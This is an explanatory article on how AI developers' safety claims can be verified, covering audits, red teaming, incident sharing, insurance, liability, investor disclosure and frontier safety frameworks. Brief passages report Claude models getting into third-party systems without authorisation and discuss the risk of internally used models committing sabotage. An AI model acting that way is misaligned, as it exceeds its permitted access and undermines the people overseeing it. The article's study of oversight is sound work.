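# Institutional mechanisms for verifiable AI development: how the organisations building AI can be held to what they say

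## What a verifiable claim is and where institutions come in

AI companies regularly make public statements about how carefully they build and release their systems, but outsiders can seldom check these statements. Institutional mechanisms for verifiable AI development are arrangements between people and organisations that make checking possible, such as audits, contracts, reporting channels, professional norms and laws. Some give developers reasons to be careful, some make their conduct visible, and some let others act when a statement turns out to be false. Researchers set out the idea in 2020. By December 2026 the White House had taken up the idea, and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) had agreed with the administration's AI task force to hire external auditors by the end of the year, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors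 to ‘monitor model safety’*.

A typical claim is "We tested this model for dangerous capabilities before release." Dangerous capabilities include helping someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. To check the claim, an outsider would need to know which version of the model the company tested and whether customers got the same one. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a test of the public version may record refusals and miss the underlying ability. A careful tester therefore asks for a variant with few safeguards. The tester also needs the questions, the scoring rules and the logs of the model's answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists all of these among the kinds of access an auditor may need. An outsider would also have to examine the company's judgement, including what it counted as dangerous, how hard its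 staff tried to draw the capability out, and whether anyone softened or withheld an unwelcome result.

Little of this is public. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user. System cards, the documents that developers publish with a model, often left out the methods and sometimes the names of the outside evaluators. Even full records would leave some questions open. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, warned in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that we may learn little from test results beyond the specific settings of the test. The company's claim could be true, and a reader could still know little about how the model behaves in use.

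### What makes a claim verifiable

Miles Brundage and a large group of co-authors (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, defined verifiable claims as falsifiable statements on which people can bring evidence and argument to bear, so as to judge how likely the statements are to be true. (Brundage, who also led the 2026 paper, ran policy research at OpenAI and has since founded a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. He has a position in this debate.)

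A claim is falsifiable if some finding could show it to be wrong. "We take safety seriously" is not falsifiable, because nothing an outsider might discover would contradict it. The claim about dangerous capabilities is, because a test log dated after the launch would count against it. Small differences in wording can decide whether a claim is falsifiable. In the White House statement quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the six companies agree to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, which can be checked by whether a contract exists on that date. In the same statement, they "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027, so a company could miss that date and still maintain that it had aimed to meet it.

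"Verifiable" has a stricter meaning elsewhere in computing. In formal verification, an engineer proves mathematically that software or hardware meets a written specification, and the proof gives certainty as long as its assumptions hold. Nobody has a mathematical specification of "dangerous", and checking a claim about an AI company gives only a degree of confidence that depends on the evidence.

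Engineers in the nuclear, aviation and defence industries organise such evidence using a pattern called Claims, Arguments and Evidence, which *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* borrows. A claim is an assertion about a system that someone wants others to accept. Evidence is the material that supports it, such as design documents, test results and past experience. An argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. Large claims break down into subclaims, and the document that sets all of this out is called an assurance case, or a safety case if the top claim concerns safety. In some industries, a regulator must be satisfied with the argument before it grants a certificate. The opening example might break down as follows.

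| Subclaim | Evidence for it | Where the argument could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The tests covered the dangers that matter | The company's list of threats and its reasons for choosing them | A serious threat is missing from the list |
| The tests could have found the capability | Questions, scoring rules, answer logs, results from a variant with few safeguards | A half-hearted test and a harmless model give the same low score |
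| The tested model is the released model | Version records | The company trained the model further after testing |
| Testing finished before release | Dated logs | The company keeps the logs itself |

In this scheme, anything a company asserts without support counts as an assumption, so a press release statement with no evidence behind it leaves every row of the table as an assumption. Some subclaims can also be established more firmly than others. Checking that the tested file matches the released file is nearly mechanical, but deciding whether the testers tried hard enough takes expert judgement, and two competent auditors might disagree. The public record is especially thin on coverage. According to Brundage and colleagues, neither companies nor evaluators typically publish a substantive account of the threats they have in mind.

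### Transparency, verification and accountability

A company is transparent when it makes information about its operations or systems available. Verification means checking whether a particular claim is true. A company is accountable when someone can make it answer for a false claim. In the opening example, the company would publish its test results in a system card, an auditor would compare the card with the logs, and a regulator, court or customer would act if the two didn't match. Any of these can happen without the others. A company can publish two hundred pages that no one checks, and an auditor can find a false statement that has no consequences for the company.

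If AI companies published everything, they would release commercially valuable material, personal data and information that would help people who want to cause harm. Developers already withhold details of how a model might assist with chemical or biological weapons. Much of the rest means little to a reader without specialist training. Brundage and colleagues conclude that transparency alone cannot support well-founded trust, though they also think companies could and should publish more than they do. They propose letting a few qualified people see the confidential material and publish their conclusions.

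It matters a great deal who checks a claim. Auditors distinguish first-party checks, in which an organisation examines itself, from second-party checks by somebody with a stake in the result, typically a customer examining a supplier, and third-party checks by an independent outsider. A company's own safety team knows the most about its systems but has the most reason to be generous, while outsiders usually know less and have less reason to be generous. Some checks do not fit neatly into one category. Brundage and colleagues count OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's systems among recent developments in third-party assessment, but direct competitors have a stake in the results.

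One approach is to give an independent party an insider's access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company laptops, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The arrangement excludes customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture, so METR would still have to take Anthropic's word on claims about architecture.

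### Institutions, software and hardware

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* sorts the ways to support a claim about an AI system into institutional, software and hardware mechanisms, which correspond to the people who direct the system, the software itself and the machines it runs on. In the opening example, an institutional mechanism would be an outside auditor who reads the test records under a confidentiality agreement and interviews the testers. A software mechanism would be an audit trail, a log that records each step of development and testing as it happens. A hardware mechanism would be a precise record of the computing power the company used. If the record showed far more than the reported project needed, an auditor would have reason to ask about unreported work.

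*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) gives institutions a foundational role because "it is people who are ultimately responsible for AI development". A manager decides whether to keep a log, whether an outsider may read it, and whether a bad result delays the launch. This responsibility does not make institutional evidence the strongest kind. The paper notes that some software techniques can limit the use of a model more tightly than the legal agreements developers rely on. For example, encryption that prevents copying protects a model better than a contract that forbids it, although somebody still has to decide to use the encryption.

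Institutional mechanisms, on the 2020 definition, are processes that shape or clarify the incentives of the people who develop AI, make their behaviour more transparent, or enable others to hold them accountable. The term takes in laws, courts and regulators, and also contracts, industry associations, professional bodies and unwritten norms. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* lists four functions for them:

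- **Clarifying goals and values.** More than 80 AI organisations had published principles by 2020. Such principles are too abstract to enforce reliably, but they fix a standard that the developer has conceded is a fair one to apply.
- **Increasing transparency.** Canada's government, for instance, built algorithmic impact assessments into its rules for automated decisions. These help the people whom a system affects to assess it.
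- **Creating incentives.** A company can change its legal form or bind itself in advance, as in the proposed Windfall Clause, under which AI firms would commit to donate a significant share of any extremely large profits. Governments can impose penalties, as the European Union does under its data protection law.
- **Exchanging information among developers.** Companies that can see their rivals behaving carefully have less reason to cut corners. Competition law limits how far this can go, since rivals who share research plans may fall foul of it.

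### The four mechanisms of 2020

The 2020 paper develops four of the many possible mechanisms in detail. The choice partly reflects the writers' expertise and the concrete next steps that came out of a workshop in April 2019, so the list is best read as a record of where the subject stood at the time.

Third-party auditing came first. An auditor with privileged access can examine what a company has good reason not to publish and report whether the company's claims are true. Nobody had established methods for doing this with AI, so the recommendation was only that a coalition of interested parties create a task force to research how to conduct and fund such audits. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist, although they placed METR's review of an Anthropic risk report on the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance. That September,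 the six companies committed to hiring auditors when they signed a White House accord on AI safety.

In a red team exercise, people look for flaws in a system by adopting an attacker's mindset and methods. The 2020 recommendation called for developers to run these exercises and share their tools and best practices. Leading companies have since promised to support red teaming by outsiders as well, in commitments announced at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, as Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. The method has advanced less than the commitments, and Brundage and colleagues report that its effectiveness still depends on the skill of the people doing it.

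Bounties invite anyone to look for flaws in AI systems. Software companies have long paid strangers who report security bugs, and the 2020 paper proposed that AI developers pilot the same thing for bias and safety problems. The analogy is imperfect because a flaw in an AI system may have no ready fix, but the paper suggested that a bounty could still be worth paying, since users benefit from knowing about the flaw. In 2026 Brundage and colleagues still drew their lessons about bounties from computer security. They also asked policymakers and developers for safe harbours to protect people who study AI systems in good faith from legal penalties.

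Incident sharing, the last of the four, is a collective action problem because everyone can learn from a disclosed failure, but only the company that discloses it is embarrassed. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* urged developers to share more about incidents, including through joint channels, and pointed to a public incident database that the Partnership on AI, a forum of companies and civil society groups, had just begun to build. By September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into third-party systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents of their own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

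### What verification cannot do

The 2020 paper acknowledges that some important claims cannot be verified at all, and that narrow claims are easier to verify than the general ones society cares about most. An auditor can confirm that a model scored below some threshold on a test of virology knowledge, but the claim "This model is safe" is harder to confirm. A developer with many confirmed narrow claims may be tempted to present them as if together they established the broad one.

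A verifiable claim can also go unverified. Customers choose products for convenience or brand loyalty, and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) holds that they should not bear the burden of demanding evidence anyway. Even proof that a company's claim is false may change nothing if the people harmed have little political power. For these reasons, the paper treats private auditing as a complement to government regulation, not a replacement. It says laws would probably be needed to make developers produce evidence for their important claims and to restrict some uses of AI outright.

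The accord of September 2026 has no such backing. President Trump called it morally binding, but it imposes no penalties, names no agency to oversee compliance and sets no detailed standard for what an auditor must test, as The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out. The deadlines agreed in December did not change that, and Stan notes that none of them fixes when the auditors must finish. A company that signs a contract with an auditor on 31 December will have kept its promise on hiring even if the audit is never completed.

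## How competition, penalties and customers shape developers' incentives

The accord of September 2026 imposes no penalties, so how far its signatories go beyond its wording depends on what they stand to lose by being careful or careless. The signatories are also rivals, and Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition can push AI companies to spend less on safety than they would prefer. All three worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper.

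### Why a careful developer may cut corners

Developing AI carefully costs money and takes time, which matters in a race. A developer has to test its systems, study their likely effects and sometimes turn down profitable work, while a rival may release first. The first company to market can lock in customers and hire scarce researchers. Askell and colleagues assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They acknowledge that this may be wrong, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and often do better. If being first brought little advantage, much of the pressure to hurry would disappear.

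Some of the harm from carelessness falls on people who never chose the product. When a court uses flawed software to predict which defendants will reoffend, the defendants suffer for the errors, not the court that bought the software. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google for more than $110 million because the AI summaries in Google's search results described a nonexistent lawsuit against it by the state's attorney general. According to *The coverage gap*, in the newsletter aicentral, the company says that customers who read this cancelled contracts and that it lost $25 million in sales in 2024. The developer pays for such losses only if someone like Wolf River wins in court.

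Buyers could reward careful developers if they could recognise them. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to show what can happen when they can't. Suppose that cars vary evenly in quality from 0 to 2, that an owner values a car at its quality, and that a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, but only the owners know the quality. At a price of 1, only people whose cars are worth less than 1 to them will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth only 0.75 to a buyer. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw, and the average car is now worth about 0.56 to a buyer. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less to a buyer than the price, so no cars are sold.

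AI buyers cannot see how much care a developer takes. Brundage and colleagues point out that a careful developer pays for its safety work, while a less careful one can make similar claims without spending as much. If customers pay both the same, the careful developer earns less. Unlike Akerlof's car sellers, who know what they are selling, AI developers may struggle to measure the safety of their own systems, so they too can learn from an outside test.

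Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names and licences among the institutions that help buyers who can't judge quality before they buy. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, and a brand lets disappointed customers retaliate by going elsewhere. Brands work well for restaurant chains, since customers find out quickly and cheaply whether a hamburger is good, but badly for rare disasters, because an AI developer can keep a good name for years while running a serious risk.

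### Two illustrative games

Two small games with invented numbers illustrate what penalties and verification can each do about this. Developers A and B each decide whether to be careful or cut corners, without seeing the other's decision. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A cuts corners | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

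If developer B is careful, developer A gets a payoff of 3 by being careful and 4 by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by cutting corners. A gains 1 by cutting corners whatever B does, and B is in the same position, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Proving to A that B is careful doesn't change A's choice, because A still prefers 4 to 3.

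A penalty for cutting corners helps if it is large enough and likely enough to be imposed. Let p be the chance that someone detects a developer cutting corners, and F the penalty, in the same units as the payoffs. Cutting corners now yields 4 − pF against a careful rival and 1 − pF against a careless one, while being careful still yields 3 and 0. Being careful is the better choice in both cases once the expected penalty, pF, exceeds 1. A penalty of 4 is enough with a 30% chance of detection (pF = 1.2) but not with a 20% chance (pF = 0.8).

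Now suppose that care pays better when everyone takes it, perhaps because customers come to trust the whole industry.

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A cuts corners | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt, in which each developer prefers to do what it expects its rival to do. If the rival is careful, being careful is worth 4 and cutting corners 3. If the rival cuts corners, being careful is worth 0 and cutting corners 1. Let q be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will be careful. Being careful is then worth 4q to A on average, and cutting corners is worth 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q, so being careful is better when q is above 50%. Once both developers have that much confidence in each other, neither needs the threat of a penalty, and an auditor who could credibly confirm that both were being careful would be enough. The auditor could also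 do harm, because a finding that B was cutting corners would give A a reason to follow. A small penalty reduces how confident each developer needs to be in the other. With pF at 0.5, the threshold for q falls from 50% to 25%.

Askell and colleagues note that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse. Both are easier to solve when developers expect to deal with each other again, because they can reward care and retaliate against carelessness. Real companies can also be careful to different degrees, and they may disagree about whether one of them has broken an agreement. A written standard and an auditor would reduce that disagreement.

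Nobody knows which game is closer to the truth. The registration statement that Anthropic filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, provides some evidence for the stag hunt. It lists the risk that a serious incident at any frontier company could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A company that believes this expects to benefit when its rivals are careful. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* interprets the same filing to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. That position fits either game, because a developer that is careful alone gets a payoff of 0 in both.

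### How large a penalty has to be

A company that gets caught usually loses business as well as paying a penalty. Call the lost business L and the gain from cutting corners G. Cutting corners stops being worthwhile when

p(F + L) > G

Suppose that skipping some tests would earn a company an extra $200 million, with a 10% chance of being caught. To deter this, the total penalty, F + L, must exceed $2 billion. If better auditing raised the chance to 50%, the penalty would only need to exceed $400 million. Better verification can therefore make up for weaker penalties, and vice versa, though no penalty deters anyone if detection is impossible.

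The formula assumes that the company has made a calculation, but Askell and colleagues point out that some companies may neglect safety without ever deciding to. It also assumes that the company can pay. A firm cannot lose more than it has, so it has a reason to give too little weight to disasters that would cost far more than that. A fixed sum also deters a company less as it grows. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. By the revenue figures Mowshowitz collects, that was about a third of the company's 2025 revenue, but only about 9% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

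### Insurers

An insurer that pays for a developer's accidents has a reason to find out how careful the developer is. It can charge careless firms more, turn them away or demand an audit first. Rune Kvist, a co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), compared this in Fortune (2025) to the discount drivers get for airbags and anti-lock brakes.

Much of the industry has instead prepared to refuse cover. Verisk, which writes the standard wording that most American commercial insurers use, has published three forms that let an insurer exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The forms exclude different combinations of physical harm, property damage and "advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quotes a lawyer who sees more and more insurers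 asking state regulators for permission to use them. According to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, similar wording is likely to spread to the policies that protect company directors. Some of this is precautionary: AIG has asked to exclude AI claims but told a regulator that it had no plans to start immediately.

An exclusion does little to reward care, because it applies to careful and careless firms alike. Akerlof described a similar problem in American health insurance in the 1960s. People over 65 struggled to buy cover at any price, because applicants knew more about their health than insurers did and rising premiums drove the healthier ones away. AI insurers also lack reliable data on past incidents, as Econofact explains, and one fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted by aicentral, thought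 insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, but not a failure of that kind. Carrier Management (2025) relayed a report that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. One person said the figure was too high, but everyone agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible claims.

Insurers often cover AI without intending to. In July 2026 AIUC, which has policies to sell, estimated with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI comes from conventional policies that do not mention it. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports both the estimate and the view of some in the industry that such warnings are overblown and serve to sell new policies. If the estimate is right, most premiums that cover AI hardly depend on how careful the developer was.

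Some underwriters have begun to ask applicants for model cards, evaluation results and plans for human oversight, according to Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026). A company's answers can become warranties, and the insurer may refuse a claim if those answers are untrue. This gives the company a financial reason to tell its insurer only what it can support, even if the public never sees the application.

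ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, is the clearest case of insurance affecting how a company tests its product. Before it got a policy for its voice agents in February 2026, it put them through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures under AIUC's standard, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026). To stay certified under the standard, a company needs fresh red teaming every quarter and a review of its controls every year, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for UiPath* (2026). ElevenLabs also says that one of its customers strengthened a voice agent while working towards certification. These accounts come from companies with products to sell. Lenny Zeltser, a security specialist, also warns that paperwork alone can satisfy some of the standard's requirements on safety and effects on society.

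ElevenLabs is not a frontier developer. Among frontier developers, the documented effect of insurance has been on how they plan to pay legal claims. OpenAI and Anthropic both considered using investors' money to settle lawsuits, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025). The Decoder reports that Brundage, whose institute is partly funded by AIUC, thinks insurers could demand audits and will probably be particularly important in spreading them.

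### Large customers and public buyers

A bank that spends heavily on AI can ask for evidence that an ordinary user can't. Brundage and colleagues argue that a single audit could serve many such buyers, sparing each the cost of examining the developer, and would help a careful developer win contracts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the market already rewards care. In Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he attributes his company's success to businesses wanting models that they can easily control and understand.

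Amodei has an obvious interest in making that claim, and it covers only part of safety. A business wants a model that follows its instructions, but it has much less reason to pay extra for one that refuses to help a stranger build a weapon. ElevenLabs's certificate is firmer evidence of customer pressure, because the company presented it as a way to reassure businesses with legal and security concerns. The harms at issue there, such as leaked data and wrong answers, fall largely on the customer.

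Governments could ask for more, because they buy on behalf of the public. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits before buying AI for sensitive fields such as health and defence, and that they require frontier developers to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. In 2026, however, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow the use of its tools in certain offensive operations, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, which draws on Politico. Anthropic's filing now lists unfavourable treatment in public procurement among the risks to its business. Other developers could reasonably conclude that they may lose government contracts if they limit how their models are used.

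Customers also have no influence over a developer that isn't trying to sell anything. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence, a frontier company that does not prioritise outside customers.

### Investors and the stock market

A company that sells shares to the American public must disclose its material risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic's filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk, compared with 38 out of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Some passages are more candid than advertising. In them, Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate or that it will correctly identify which capabilities to restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It also warns that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages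 of risks* reports.

However, long lists of risks are normal in these documents, and a warning that something might go wrong helps protect the company if it does. Such lists contain few statements an outsider could test. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, so that the company looks as ordinary as possible. If so, writing for investors may have made the company less frank.

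Shareholders who dislike what Anthropic discloses will have little power to change it. The founders jointly control one share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose five members have no financial stake can elect most of the board, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Investors can still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for the company to raise money. The structure also protects Anthropic from shareholders who want it to spend less on safety. Going public has changed what the company discloses, but there is little sign so far that investors have changed how it tests its models.

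### Liability

Courts can make a developer pay for harm to people who never bought its product. OpenAI faces copyright suits from authors and *The New York Times*. It also faces a suit from the family of a teenager who, they say, used ChatGPT before dying by suicide. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, the month after the family sued. The timing suggests the lawsuit influenced the decision, although bad publicity alone might have had the same effect.

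Liability probably encourages more care when insurance does not cover the full cost. Anthropic is paying part of its $1.5 billion settlement from its own resources, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. A fully insured company would have had less reason to avoid a repeat, a problem economists call moral hazard. By refusing cover, insurers may have given the largest developers a stronger incentive to be careful, at least about harms they can pay for.

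Much of the liability for harm from AI falls on someone other than the developer. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a discount, the airline had to honour it. Courts also struggle with harms that have many causes, such as a general loss of trust in online information, and Askell and colleagues doubt that the law can keep up if the technology develops very quickly. According to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*, the United States has not resolved who should be liable for harm from frontier AI. Opponents of a liability shield say that fear of lawsuits makes developers manage their risks, and they would presumably object for the same reason to shielding only developers that pass an audit.

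### Losses to the firm and losses to society

Insurers and investors care about what a disaster would cost the company, but society could lose far more, and future generations cannot sue or claim for their losses. AIUC estimates that an AI catastrophe might cause about $100 billion in direct damage. OpenAI's reported $300 million of insurance would cover 0.3% of that. An insurer whose liability stops at $300 million has no financial reason to worry about the rest, and shareholders can lose only what they have invested.

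*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes making the industry bear more of the loss from a catastrophe. The frontier companies would insure one another through a mutual, a not-for-profit insurer that they would own together. Because each company would help to pay for its rivals' accidents, it would have a reason to check on them. This would make the prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt, in which each company does best by cooperating as long as the others do too. If a disaster bankrupted the company responsible, the others would have to meet the remaining claims. The paper also raises the possibility of strict liability, under which a company pays for certain catastrophes even if nobody proves that it was negligent, as in nuclear power. It argues that doing nothing has a drawback too, because companies that expect the government to step in after a catastrophe have less reason to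 prevent one.

The nuclear industry gives this reply some support. American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Askell and colleagues report that it is generally considered more successful than the chemical industry's equivalent, Responsible Care. They suggest this may be because the institute has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can impose real sanctions. An AI mutual without a regulator's backing might do no better than Responsible Care.

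Other supporters of insurance also see a role for government. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours compulsory insurance for frontier AI, with a mandate that is narrow, deep and restrictive rather than broad and shallow. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four policy interventions to build an insurance market, though the aim is to speed up the use of AI. Brundage and colleagues think insurance suits the everyday risks of AI in use better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. They treat compulsory audits as a hedge in case market pressure is too weak.

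## What companies promise and publish about safety

Insurers, customers and investors learn much of what they know about how careful a developer is from documents the developer writes. Many companies have a safety framework, which sets out the dangers they will test for and what they will do if they find them. They usually publish a system card with each new model. Every few months, Anthropic also publishes a risk report that makes a case for how much risk its models pose, including some that only its own staff use. All of these documents contain promises as well as facts, and outsiders can hold a company to a promise only if it is clear what would count as breaking it.

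### What makes a promise checkable

An outsider can check a promise if it names who must act, what event obliges them to, what they must do, the deadline, and the record that will show they did it. One clause in Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), comes close to naming all five. If Anthropic determines that a model it uses internally poses significantly more risk than any it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks within 30 days. The clause covers the risk that a model with wide access to sensitive systems commits sabotage, and the risk that it speeds up AI research so much that further dangers arrive quickly.

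Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic recommends safety measures for the whole industry. It says it will "strive to advance" them by setting an example, working on unsolved technical problems and lobbying for them.

| | Riskier internal models | Industry-wide recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Trigger | Anthropic determines that a model poses significantly more risk | None |
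| Action | Publish an analysis of the model's risks | "Strive to advance" the recommendations |
| Deadline | 30 days after the determination | None |
| Record | The published analysis, though not necessarily the date of the determination | None |

The main weakness of the 30-day clause is that the period starts when Anthropic reaches a conclusion, not when its staff start using the model. A company could take four months to reach that conclusion and still have 30 days left, and if it never did, it would have no obligation under the clause. Outsiders can see that an analysis has appeared, but they would need access to internal emails or minutes to tell whether it was on time. Anthropic does undertake to commission an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed its main procedures, and the reviewer could ask when it reached the conclusion.

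Anthropic's promise to publish a risk report every three to six months is easier to check because it only requires comparing the reports' dates, though a report published on time may still describe a dangerous model. METR lists its reviews of reports dated February and August 2026, about as far apart as the promise allows.

It would be almost impossible to prove that Anthropic had failed to strive, since one blog post might count as advocacy. The wording in xAI's framework is looser still. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes a passage in which xAI outlines the thresholds, metrics and procedures that it "may utilize" to manage risk. xAI could use none of them and still be consistent with that wording.

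Companies can have good reasons for vague wording. Anthropic, for example, says it cannot yet give much detail about which tests will show that a model has crossed its thresholds. A company that committed to a particular test in 2023 might now be running one that no longer provides useful information.

### What the frameworks have in common

METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had done so. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of the documents, named six signatories that had not, including Mistral and Zhipu AI.

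Most frameworks follow the same logic. The company picks a threat, such as biological weapons, defines a level of capability at which a model would make that threat seriously worse, and tests its models against that threshold. If a model reaches it, the company must protect the model better against theft and misuse, or stop if it can't. OpenAI, for example, sets its "High" threshold for biology at a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and requires safeguards before such a model is released. A "Critical" model, which might help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

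METR compared the twelve frameworks and counted how many contained each of nine elements.

| Element | Frameworks, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of a model in use | 12 |
| Oversight of whether the company follows the framework | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection against theft of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | 11 |
| Capability thresholds that call for new safeguards | 9 |
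| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| A timetable for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that try to draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

The count records whether an element is present, not how strong it is. METR includes xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds, even though xAI says only that it "may" use them. The last row matters most for interpreting a low score. Five companies had published frameworks without saying they would try to avoid half-hearted tests.

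Companies also define their thresholds differently. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Microsoft distinguishes between help for people with a doctorate and help for people with a science degree. Two companies could therefore run identical tests on identical models and truthfully report different conclusions about whether their models had crossed the threshold.

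### How companies have revised their promises

OpenAI once said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025 it rewrote its Preparedness Framework to allow the release of high-risk models with suitable safeguards. It also said it would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released something similar, as Fortune (2025) reported. The company moved the risk of political persuasion from the framework to its terms of service. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), a critic found the new structure more sensible but objected that OpenAI did not state how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. Without that, the critic argued, the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

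Anthropic made the most disputed change in February 2026. Earlier versions of its policy had committed it not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if those protections fell behind. Version 3.0 dropped that language. It also changed a demanding security standard, meant to stop governments from stealing a model, from a company commitment to a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic kept its existing protections.

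The company's main reason was competition. It argued that if it paused while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the prisoner's dilemma again. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) sets out another, less obvious reason for Anthropic's change of policy. Under the old policy, the company had to adopt very costly protections or even pause if a model crossed a threshold, which gave it a reason not to declare that one had. Deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold also left much room for judgement. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but added that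 ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, it abolished that threshold and kept only a much higher one. Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it had judged the model to be below the threshold, but it no longer had to show that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels when a model reached the lower threshold.

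*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, and some that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, point out that the promise had never been unconditional, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a rival was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent ones. The 2023 wording reserved this exception for an "extreme emergency", and Anthropic broadened it in the second version. Williams and Freund also think that Anthropic let people believe the promise was firmer than it was. On balance, they prefer an honest retreat to a commitment that the company would not have kept, but they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse.

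On either reading, anyone relying on a framework faces the risk that the company will change a promise before it is tested. By Anthropic's account, the situation that would have required it to pause alone had not yet arisen when it withdrew that promise, so nobody could see whether it would have kept it. Anthropic's board must approve any revision, and the company publishes each new version with a list of changes. But a new version can take effect on the day it appears. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so an auditor would need to know which one applied on the day of each decision.

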